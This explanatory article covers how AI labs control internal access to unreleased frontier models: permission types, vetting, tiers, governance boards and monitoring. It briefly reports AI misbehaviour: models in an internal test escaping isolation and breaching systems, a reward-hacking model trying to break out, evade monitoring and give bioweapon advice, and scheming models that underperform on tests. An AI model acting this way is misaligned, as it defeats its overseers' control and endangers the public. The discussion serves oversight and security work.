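# Who May Use a Frontier AI Model Inside the Lab: Access Tiers and Security Clearance

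## Why labs limit the use of their own models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, called labs, include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT. Their staff work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can, and some models never go on sale. A lab must decide which employees and contractors may use an unreleased model, for what work, and after what checks. Other AI programs now use these models too, so the lab must also decide what those programs may do with them.

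A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Training sets the weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the owner's involvement. Ordinary users don't have access to the weights. They send text and get text back. The company builds a working system around the weights, with instructions that precede every request (the system prompt), filters that screen questions and answers, and tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A system that can carry out a complex task with some independence, choosing its own steps, is called an AI agent.

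### Use before release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. This stage falls between development, when the model is unfinished and nobody relies on it yet, and external deployment, or release, when customers can use it. An internally deployed model does real work, but outsiders see almost none of it, although frontier-AI laws in California and New York explicitly cover internal use.

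In late 2026 the strongest models in existence are at this stage. In August Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and which it had no plan to release. Staff were using it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told reporters that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

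Labs have models in-house before releasing them to the public. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, dated its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used the model before its release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study for the research organisation Apollo Research, notes an earlier case in which OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

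The size of the internal models' lead is harder to establish. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company sells. The sources are anonymous, but some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The same sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If a model is never released, the lab's internal rules are the only rules on who may use it.

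### How internal use differs from release

Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from release by how the company configures the system, who has what access to it, and what they use it for.

A model's configuration determines what a user can get out of it. Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it. Inside the lab, they often use a helpful-only version, which is trained to comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of some research, such as safety testing. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 to find out how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Testers would have learned little about this ability from a version that refused the task.

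The model's training is only part of this, because a company can also loosen or tighten the safeguards around a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes directly only to vetted individuals and organisations. Contractors, as well as permanent staff, may work with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for Anthropic's contractors for eleven months, over some 133 million exchanges.

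An internal system may also be able to do far more than a public chatbot, such as read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs.

A customer uses a released model through an interface that meters and logs each request and offers few settings. Some employees can also rewrite the system prompt, adjust the guidelines for the model's behaviour or connect it to different tools. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with these permissions could redirect the system toward harmful goals, either on purpose or through a badly written prompt. Stix and colleagues note, for example, that an employee with full control of the system prompt could instruct the model always to act in that employee's own interest. The users may also be AI systems, since in some set-ups one system decides which others to call on, with little human involvement.

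Internal uses also carry higher stakes. A lab can give an internal model detailed data on its customers' behaviour or confidential business plans. It can also have the model design experiments and write code for the next model, which is the use that most affects the pace of the technology. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic and has seen its internal models at work, but the essay also argues for a policy that depends on this claim.

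Labs have decent reasons to restrict their own staff less than the public. A company knows its employees and controls the machines they work on, and safeguards tend to reduce performance. But Stix and colleagues argue that labs also have less motive to be cautious internally, because an unsafe internal tool does less damage to a lab's reputation than an unsafe product. Writing in 2025 with little public evidence, they called their account of internal systems speculative. Disclosures in 2026 support a good part of it, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI.

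### Theft, insider misuse and misaligned models

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, argues that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills in November 2026: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For most other products, testing before sale is enough because the danger falls on the buyer, and a car that never leaves the factory hurts nobody on the road. METR named three dangers of keeping a powerful model in-house, and limiting who may use the model addresses each to a different degree.

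One reason to limit use is the risk of theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's monitoring and filters, and one who learns the lab's research secrets, such as its training methods, can use them to build another model. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors among the possible outside attackers. METR points out that the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody is using them. A company can end customer misuse, by contrast, by withdrawing the model, and staff misuse by stopping internal use.

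Letting fewer employees access the weights leaves a foreign agency fewer people to bribe or threaten, and a hacker fewer accounts to take over. It does not stop an attacker who enters the storage system through a flaw in its software. Barring an employee from chatting with the model does little to protect the weights, because chatting does not expose the files. Research secrets are even harder to contain, because a researcher who leaves for a competitor can use training methods they remember.

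Limits on people's access most directly address misuse by an insider, someone who uses legitimate access for ends that the company or the public would reject. METR mentions ideological and practical motives. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who misuses the internal system outright, or who tampers with the data for the next training run so that the new model, and later ones built with its help, stay secretly loyal to that employee. Limiting who can use helpful-only models and who can alter training data keeps everyone else from asking such a model for help with a weapon or planting a backdoor in the data.

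The people who keep their access remain a risk, and shrinking the group can make that risk harder to see. If only a few executives can use the strongest model, few colleagues can notice what they do with it. Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight then. METR worried about insiders partly because society probably does not want a handful of people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system.

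The remaining danger comes from the model itself. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used heavily while most customers had no access to it, describes how a model with broad access inside a company could exploit or tamper with the company's systems or decisions on its own, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make later disasters more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in certain contexts, as less likely in external use than in internal use. That month the company raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

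The most serious incident that labs disclosed that summer happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several milder cases at Anthropic, all with minimal effect on the outside world.

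A stricter list of authorised people would not have prevented the July incident. The test was routine, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to the models' attempts to solve it, not to a rogue employee. The useful safeguards against a misaligned model are limits on the networks, files and tools it can reach, and monitoring by people or automated systems. Limiting employees' access also helps a little, because an agent working through an employee's account can reach whatever the employee can.

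### Need and trust

A lab that restricts access has to determine separately whether each person needs the model for their work and whether the lab can trust them with it. Governments have long handled secret documents this way, and labs' vocabulary for access comes largely from them.

Need-to-know means that a person gets access only if their current work requires it, whatever their rank. Least privilege is a related rule that gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires. For example, a tester whose task is to question a model can send it questions but cannot rewrite its system prompt or copy its weights.

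Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct, before and during their access, to judge whether they can be trusted. If the checks go well, the lab may grant a clearance, a formal decision that the person may be trusted with a given level of access. A company can issue its own clearances, which are distinct from the security clearances that governments grant.

A clearance makes a person eligible for access but doesn't grant it. For example, an engineer who has passed a lab's strictest vetting might maintain the software that schedules jobs in its data centres, while another team tests what a helpful-only model knows about dangerous pathogens. The engineer's job doesn't require using that model, so under need-to-know the engineer gets no access. If the engineer joins the testing team, they will need access and will already have the clearance. Their access should end with the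 project, even though the lab trusts them as much as before. Need-to-know restricts even trusted people because vetting sometimes clears the wrong person, and a thief can steal an honest person's password. Each unneeded permission increases the damage either could do.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that AI companies adopt "tiered access levels based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance", which leaves clearance optional. At the time, they could not tell from public information whether any lab widened access to a new model in stages among its own staff. Anthropic has since described a review that takes place before internal deployment, and it vets outsiders who want direct access to Mythos, but neither is a system of clearances for employees.

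## The kinds of access a lab can grant separately

An access tier is a defined set of permissions over a model, given to people or AI agents who meet stated conditions. To set up tiers, a lab first has to distinguish the kinds of access it can grant. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask labs to report separately on three kinds. Inference means sending the model requests and reading its answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which changes its weights. Weight access means being able to reach the files that store the weights. They also ask for a separate count of the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

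A finer split gives eight permissions, ranked roughly by potential harm, from querying a model with its public safeguards on to accessing the raw weights and the lab's training methods. Some permissions effectively include others. Anyone who can fine-tune a model freely can train away its refusals, so restricting access to helpful-only models does little if every researcher can fine-tune.

### Asking the model questions

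Nearly everyone at a lab, including the sales team, has some use for a model with the safeguards that customers get. If the model is already on sale, this access gives a malicious employee almost nothing, since anyone can buy the same thing. The lab can also close the account at any time.

An unreleased model is more useful to a bad actor than a released one with the same safeguards, because outsiders have not prepared for what it can do. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic was using an early version internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks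 before it announced the model. An employee who used it to attack other people's software in those weeks would have faced defenders who had no warning.

Product engineers need unreleased models to build products on, and testers need them to find faults. The lab can withdraw this access too, but a departing employee might keep answers the model has already given, such as a list of software flaws or a large set of outputs that a competitor could use to train its own model.

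The same is true of a helpful-only version, whose answers can be much more harmful. People who measure what malicious users could do with a model plausibly need one. Delaney and colleagues point to a virology trial in which Anthropic compared people using a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview with people using an older model and people with no AI help. Outside such work, few employees have a reason to use a model that never refuses. A bad actor who got weapon instructions from one could keep them after losing the account.

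### Acting through the model and altering it

Access is riskier still when the model runs as an agent with company credentials, the passwords and keys that open internal systems. Engineers and researchers increasingly depend on such agents. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything the company knew. Constantin reports that the check took 24 minutes. A spy with the same agent and access could search a company's secrets about as quickly.

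A lab can cancel an agent's credentials in minutes, but it then has to find out what the agent did with them, such as changing code or copying other passwords. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the incidents in the August report it covers, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A lab should record whether a person may launch agents alongside that person's other permissions.

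Fine-tuning is ordinary work for researchers who study or improve a model's behaviour, but it can also produce a dangerous model, sometimes on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on how cheating in training affects behaviour. Researchers further trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. A saboteur with permission to fine-tune could make such a model and pass it off as a normal one.

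The lab can delete a bad fine-tuned model if it knows which one it is. Undoing the model's effects gets harder once colleagues have used it to write code or generate training data, because those effects have then spread to other systems.

Changing or switching off safeguards and monitoring is more dangerous than using a model without them, because the change can affect everyone else's use. The engineers who maintain the filters need permission to make such changes. A tester only needs the filters off for a particular test, and someone else can switch them off for that test alone.

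For eleven months, Anthropic's contractors worked without biological filters. According to Constantin, a single flag meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging for roughly 50,000 people whom outside vendors had vetted. No malice was involved. A lab could avoid part of this by requiring separate permissions to turn off filters and logging, since some tests need a model without filters but hardly any need logging turned off.

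Although restoring a safeguard takes moments, finding out what happened while it was off can take a large search. Anthropic had a Claude model read every message people had sent during one such lapse. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

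### Weights and training methods

The very few people who need to read or move the raw weights are the engineers who maintain the storage and the systems that serve the model. Researchers run jobs that load the weights, but they don't need to be able to copy the files. A lab can keep the weights in a sealed environment, or enclave, that lets researchers run these jobs without letting them copy the files.

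Anyone who copies the weights also has every lower permission. The lab can't recall the copy, and closing the thief's account doesn't affect it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want labs to also count the people who can access the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard could not handle sophisticated insiders at the time.

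Companies' published policies focus more on access to weights than on most other permissions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on securing weights in 11 of the 12 policies that AI developers had published by December 2025.

A lab cannot take back its training code and methods either once they leak. Pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, need to see much of this material to do their jobs. It is debatable whether it should be guarded more closely than the weights. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but would need a great deal of computing power to train a model using the methods alone. However, newer models will surpass the stolen one, and the methods help to build those newer models.

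Reading the code is also much less dangerous than changing it. A salesperson who reads the training code out of curiosity creates a confidentiality problem, but someone who can edit it undetected could alter every later model. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue employee or model could corrupt the training code or the AI systems that grade a model during training.

### An example matrix

The table below describes a fictional lab, not any company's actual practice. "Standing" means the person has the permission as part of the job. "Project" means the person has it for a named piece of work, with an end date. "Two-person" refers to the two-person rule, under which two authorised people must approve each change.

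| Permission | Safety evaluator | Pretraining researcher | Product engineer | Salesperson | Contractor who rates answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query with public safeguards | Standing | Standing | Standing | Standing | Standing |
| Query an unreleased model | Standing | Standing | Project | No | Project |
| Query a helpful-only version | Project | No | No | No | No |
| Run an agent with company credentials | Project | Standing | Standing | No | No |
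| Fine-tune | Project | Project | No | No | No |
| Change safeguards or monitoring | No | No | Two-person | No | No |
| Read or move raw weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| See training code and methods | No | Standing, own area only | No | No | No |

No role has the most access of every kind. The safety evaluator can use the most compliant version of the model but can't see how the lab trained it. The pretraining researcher knows the lab's most valuable secrets but has no access to a helpful-only version, and the lab would need to check that a fine-tuning project wasn't a way of making one. The product engineer maintains the filters in the company's products, so this lab lets the engineer change them with a colleague's approval. Only a small infrastructure team, separate from these five roles, can copy the weights.

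Several cells are debatable. A salesperson preparing for a launch may need a few days with the new model, and an evaluator who suspects that a model has learned to cheat may need to look at the training code. The contractor column is probably the hardest to settle. Some contractors are hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses, and they may need to use it with fewer safeguards than most employees have. But Constantin reports that Anthropic admitted that, before April 2026, a person planning harm could probably have got such a job through one of its vendors.

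Separate permissions also limit the damage when one of them fails. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the flaw made it possible to query Mythos Preview without its biological filters. According to Constantin, the contractors did not obtain weights or customer data, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the same key had opened the weight files, the contractors could have copied them before Anthropic responded.

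### What companies say they do

The best comparison across companies comes from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends out for its index. It asks which safeguards a company requires for "broad internal deployments of frontier AI models", and defines these as cases where many teams have the model for normal use. Companies can tick any of the following:

- filters against misuse, including biological and cyber misuse, while the model is running
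- restricting helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, for a limited time
- logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days
- a written plan to start logging once models reach a given level of ability
- analysing all internal use for abnormal activity
- live monitoring, with automatic editing or replacement of suspicious outputs

They can also tick "none of the above" or write their own answer. The Future of Life Institute has published three rounds of replies, in its summer 2025 survey, its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, and the summer 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June.

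| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not respond | Own answer: depends on product, filter, type of harm and use | Same answer |
| OpenAI | Own answer: refers to its safety framework | Same answer | Own answer: refers to monitoring of coding agents |
| Google DeepMind | Did not respond | Responded, but no answer shown here | Responded, but no answer shown here |
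| Meta | Did not respond | Did not respond | Responded, but no answer shown here |
| xAI | 30-day logs | Misuse filters; time-limited helpful-only access | Did not respond |
| Z.ai | Misuse filters; time-limited helpful-only access; 30-day logs; analysis of use; live monitoring | Time-limited helpful-only access; 30-day logs | Misuse filters; 30-day logs; analysis of use; live monitoring |
| DeepSeek | Did not respond | Did not respond | Did not respond |
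| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | Did not respond | Did not respond |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | Did not respond |

Access to helpful-only models is the permission that most directly helps someone who wants a weapon. In winter 2025, two companies, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, reported that they put time limits on this access. None of the nine companies reported doing so in the published 2026 answers. A company that left the box unticked may still have the rule, and the question excludes models that only a few teams can use, where the rules may be stricter.

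These answers are self-reported, and the changes between rounds are a reason for caution. Z.ai reported five safeguards, then two, then four, so either it rewrote its rules twice in a year or different people filled in the form differently. In winter 2025, xAI reported having the limit on helpful-only models but also said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment. Z.ai's answers also matter less because it publishes the weights of its frontier models, so anyone with the skill and the computers can remove a released model's refusals.

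Keeping logs for 30 days is also a modest standard. It would help a lab investigate something a colleague noticed last week, but Anthropic's contractor problem lasted eleven months, and a lab that deleted its records after 30 days could have examined only the last month.

OpenAI's 2026 answer is more detailed than its earlier ones, though it is more about monitoring agents than deciding who may use them. A monitoring model reads the full record of OpenAI's standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and raises an alert when an action seems to conflict with the user's intent or company policy. OpenAI also said that deploying a model with strong hacking ability internally is a risk in itself, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards.

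Outside the survey, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also wrote that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It did not say how many accounts were involved, and those controls may not stop someone acting deliberately.

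The Future of Life Institute quotes a commitment in Anthropic's safety framework to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic ties this commitment to a future level of automated research. The framework includes other measures only as recommendations for the whole industry: dividing up internal access, preventing unauthorised changes to models and enforcing a usage policy on everyone "up to and including the CEO".

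The other 2026 frameworks the institute reviewed focus less on individual permissions. Google DeepMind would add safeguards to risky internal deployments if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, and Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The institute found no public plan for monitoring and controlling internal deployment at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral or Z.ai.

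Companies have been more specific about what they give outside testers. In the winter 2025 survey, OpenAI and xAI reported letting outside testers use a helpful-only or similarly unrestricted model before release, and Google DeepMind reported switching off the relevant filters. No company reported letting testers fine-tune without safety checks or access the weights, although the survey listed both options.

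Independent evidence on access inside a lab is scarce. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites one useful exception, in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise tested whether certain controls worked but did not establish how many people hold each permission.

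California requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories to describe how they use their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a company must disclose about its internal deployments. They propose that labs state roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and what tiers apply. Delaney and colleagues propose that labs tell regulators confidentially how many people have each tier of access, because describing the defences publicly could help a malicious insider get around them.

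## Deciding who needs access

In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding who gets each of the permissions a lab can grant. They call it a first prototype, and it does not describe how any lab operates. A company would complete the steps before its staff start using a new model.

### The procedure step by step

The procedure builds on the frontier safety policies that many leading labs already have, which state what safeguards each dangerous ability would trigger. Labs have used these policies mainly to prepare for release, and Stix and colleagues want them to extend the policies explicitly to internal use. They call the triggers tripwires, and a model that crosses none of them needs no extra safeguards.

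An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff, with help from outside experts, tests the model before other employees can use it. At a minimum, the team tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. A scheming model could deliberately underperform on every other test and so appear harmless. The team then applies the safeguards the policy prescribes for the results. It also writes a report on the tests and safeguards, and a system card describing the model's abilities.

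Both documents go to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which decides whether the company may use the model internally. The board can ask for more tests or consult its own experts. If it approves the model, it writes an internal usage policy stating which employees and AI systems may use the model, for what purposes and under what conditions. The team opens access only after the board has written this policy. The team then keeps testing the model, while the board checks that people follow the policy. The board could review usage daily and audit permissions regularly, especially after a near miss or when someone discovers a new ability in the model.

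Stix and colleagues lean towards a board of independent experts from outside the company, because employees have more conflicts of interest. If a model becomes important to national security, they suggest the board's members could come from government agencies. Such a board might insist on background checks before staff get access.

The usage policy would have at least two tiers. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security research teams, and selected AI systems would get full access. Other people, teams (such as product and sales) and AI systems would get limited access or none. Permissions should become narrower as models become more capable. The company would reassess need for each new model, so access to one model would not entitle anyone to use its successor. For example, a lab might let all its engineers use a model that writes good code, but restrict the next one to a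 few teams after tests show that it can break into well-protected systems.

This narrowing rule works against a lab's commercial interest, since the most capable model is also the most useful one. The proposal sets no test for when permissions may widen again, though a lab might reasonably relax them after software makers have fixed the flaws that a model can find.

The procedure also has a gap at the start, because evaluators have to use the model before the board decides who may use it. Stix and colleagues want evaluators to be able to read the model's reasoning, fine-tune the model and connect it to tools. Evaluators would therefore have some of the broadest permissions before a usage policy exists. A lab that adopted the procedure would need a separate, short list of authorised people for the testing stage.

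### The precedent in chemical regulation

Stix and colleagues reviewed US rules on pathogens, chemicals, pesticides, aircraft and nuclear reactors to find out how other industries control products before sale. They modelled the usage policy partly on a rule about new chemicals. A company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially. Section 720.38 of the federal chemical regulations (eCFR) allows an exemption for test marketing. EPA's *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains that test marketing lets a company find out whether customers will accept a product and how much they are likely to buy.

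The applicant states the largest quantity it will make, the largest number of people who may receive the chemical, how many may be exposed to it and for how long, and the length of the trial. EPA then has 45 days to approve or refuse, and it can add restrictions. The regulation sets no maximum number of people, but EPA holds the applicant to the number it proposes. For instance, EPA's *Certain Chemicals; Approval of a Test Marketing Exemption* (1994) allowed Toranaga Technologies to supply an ink additive to 25 customers for 24 months. The company had to keep records of every shipment for five years, and EPA could withdraw its approval if new information cast significant doubt on the chemical's safety.

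A lab could copy most of this, including the stated use, the end date, the records and the power to withdraw approval. The limit on the number of people may be the most useful part because it makes managers rank their requests. If a lab allows only 25 people to use a helpful-only model, a 26th can join only when someone else leaves. The two tiers that Stix and colleagues describe include no such limit.

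The comparison is imperfect because test marketing involves outside customers, while the users of an internal model are mostly the company's own staff. Section 720.36, the exemption for research and development, is closer to a lab's situation, and it doesn't limit how many employees may handle a new chemical. To qualify, the company must make only small quantities, warn the people working with the chemical about any health risks it has identified, and have a technically qualified person use it or directly supervise its use. A lab that followed these rules would describe the AI system's dangers to every user, as Stix and colleagues also recommend, but it could still open the system to its entire staff.

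The chemicals in these trials were also fairly harmless. EPA found no significant concerns about the ink additive. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) approved 19 more exemptions, citing low toxicity or low expected exposure for each. A cap on customers limits accidental exposure even if nobody checks whether the customers are trustworthy. A lab also has to worry about deliberate misuse, and one badly chosen user out of 25 could be enough to cause it. US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins fit that problem better. They require an organisation to register with the health department before it possesses the material for any purpose, and to undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

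Finally, EPA is independent of the applicants, and it expects some of them to game the rules. It looks closely at companies that simultaneously apply for a test-marketing exemption and full review of the same chemical, because they may simply want an answer in 45 days instead of 90. Lab employees could have a similar motive. If safety research is the quickest route to a restricted model, some people will describe their product work as safety research.

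### Objections to the proposal

Two tiers are too few for a lab that can grant eight different permissions. A security researcher who needs to question a helpful-only model doesn't need to copy its weights, but "full access" suggests both. The lower tier groups a product engineer who tests the model every day with a salesperson who never opens it. Stix and colleagues call two tiers a minimum and recognise that some people need only specific features, which answers the objection in principle but leaves most of the design work to each company.

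They also write that some people "may have a justifiable need" for access and others may not, but they don't define need or explain how to tell who has it. The definition matters because a stronger model speeds up most kinds of work at a lab. If need means that the work would go better with the model, almost everyone qualifies. If it means that the work would otherwise be impossible, few of the Anthropic engineers who used the unreleased Model 2 would qualify, since most could presumably have done the same work more slowly with an older model. The company would then lose much of the benefit of having the new one.

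A workable definition of need probably has to start with uses. The board could list the tasks that justify using the model, such as testing its hacking ability or writing training code. Applicants would then show that they are doing one of those tasks and that a weaker model or more limited access would not be enough. Choosing the tasks would still be difficult, but the board would do it once for the whole company rather than for each applicant.

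Managers are badly placed to apply such a test. Approving a request helps their team work faster, but if the access later leads to a theft or an accident, most of the harm falls on the rest of the company or on the public. Refusing a request causes an immediate argument with a colleague and perhaps a missed deadline. Even a manager who cares about safety will tend to approve, since each request looks harmless by itself.

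Stix and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a board, preferably of outsiders, write the policy. But a board can't examine the daily work of every employee at a large lab, and the proposal leaves enforcement to the Internal Deployment Team. The team's members are company employees, possibly with other jobs there, and they may answer to the same executives as the managers whose requests they refuse. The board also learns about the model largely from this team's report. It could catch a team that approves everyone if it uses its powers to order audits and bring in outside experts.

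The procedure also depends on accurate tests. If the team underestimates a model, no tripwire goes off and the usage policy will be too loose. To address this, Stix and colleagues want the team to retest models that stay in use for a long time. They also expect that labs will eventually need to check whether their safeguards would hold against a scheming model that had passed every test.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can overrule its own board. Stix and colleagues concede in a footnote that an external board may fail if others have the authority to disband it or reverse its decisions. They cite the aftermath of decisions by OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left.

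Their remedy is to involve government. An agency could supply the board's members, or it could receive the board's documents and veto certain decisions. That would make the board much harder to ignore, but a company could not set this up alone. Without it, the board's authority depends on executives who want to use the model. The board would still be of some use, since executives who overrule a written decision leave evidence.

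### The life of an access request

A usage policy has to work for individual requests, which arrive every day from people in a hurry. Stix and colleagues suggest useful tools for handling these requests, including training before access, approval by more than one person, access tokens that expire, and regular audits of permissions. A fictional case shows how a lab could combine them.

Mara tests how a lab's models respond to medical questions. Hospital microbiologists have complained that the current model refuses to answer them, and she wants to know whether its unreleased successor will do the same. She applies for permission to fine-tune the new model, planning to train away its refusals and compare the two versions.

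The form asks the applicant for her purpose, the permission she wants, why a narrower one won't do, and an end date. Her first draft gives the purpose as "safety research", and the form comes back. She then writes that she will compare how the ordinary version and an unrestricted version of the model answer 400 questions from hospital laboratories. A reviewer can later check her logs against this description.

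Mara's manager confirms that the project exists and that she works on it. A member of the Internal Deployment Team, who has no stake in Mara's deadline, decides whether she gets access. Because the request involves biology and a model without refusals, a biosecurity specialist must also approve it.

The approvers notice that the lab already has a helpful-only version of the new model, so Mara doesn't need to make one. She doesn't need an open-ended conversation with it either, so they let her send it only her 400 questions, from a single isolated workspace with logging on. Mara completes a short training course and receives an access token that expires automatically after six weeks.

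Three weeks later, a reviewer compares the logs with the application and finds that Mara has sent 25 questions that were not on her list. They were follow-ups to confusing answers, so the reviewer adds a small allowance for such questions. If the extra questions had been about growing a dangerous virus, the reviewer would have suspended her access and called the security team.

In the fifth week, Mara moves to a voice products team and no longer needs the helpful-only model. Her transfer in the personnel system cancels her permission that same day, before the token expires. Tomas, who takes over the project, has to submit his own application. If he needs more than the remaining week, he must explain what is left to do.

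Cancelling Mara's token leaves other access open. The AI agent she set up to send questions overnight has its own credentials. The model's answers are in a shared folder that 40 people can open. She is also still in the user group she joined to get the isolated workspace, and membership also gives her access to two other restricted tools. All of this stays in place if the lab checks only her personal account.

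Unused permissions tend to build up. When an employee changes teams, the new manager requests the access they need but has little reason to ask what they should lose, so employees who have moved several times may end up with the most access. A transfer can trigger a review of an employee's access, but agents and shared accounts are never transferred. Automatic renewal makes a six-week permission permanent. When a new model arrives, the simplest way to set up access is to copy the old model's access list, which carries over every outdated permission and skips the fresh assessment that Stix and colleagues recommend.

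Unused permissions can accumulate quickly. Suppose a lab gives each of its 1,000 technical staff three project permissions a year and fails to cancel one in ten when the work ends. It then adds 300 unused permissions a year and has 900 after three years. If every permission instead expires within 90 days of the end of the work, the lab will have about 75 unused ones at any time, even if it still fails to cancel one in ten when the work ends.

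Unused permissions go unnoticed, but a thief who takes over an account can use them immediately, and the access will look authorised in the logs. A lab can reduce this risk by cancelling any permission that its holder hasn't used for, say, a month, and letting people reapply. Reapplying has to be quick, because some people will need the access again just after losing it.

### Compartments at AI companies

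In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had introduced a system of compartments called "information tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), employees could get information about a project only after the company had "read them in", an expression from intelligence work. The tents separated code, data and even conversations between teams.

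OpenAI used tenting in 2024 while it was developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry internally. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. The company tightened its rules further after January 2025, when China's DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed had been trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

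At first, "you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times about OpenAI's tents. The same person said OpenAI later began telling more people about the particular things they needed to know, but not about others. This is some evidence for the objection that two tiers are too few, since OpenAI found an all-or-nothing system hard to work with and moved to smaller compartments. Even so, the restrictions reportedly made it harder for teams to work together.

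Tenting only partly settles who needs a model. It controls who may know about a project, mainly to keep secrets from competitors, while a usage policy controls who may use the resulting model and for what. Neither account explains who decided which employees to brief, how they judged need, or whether people lost access when they left a project. Both rely on the same Financial Times report and its anonymous sources, so they don't confirm each other.

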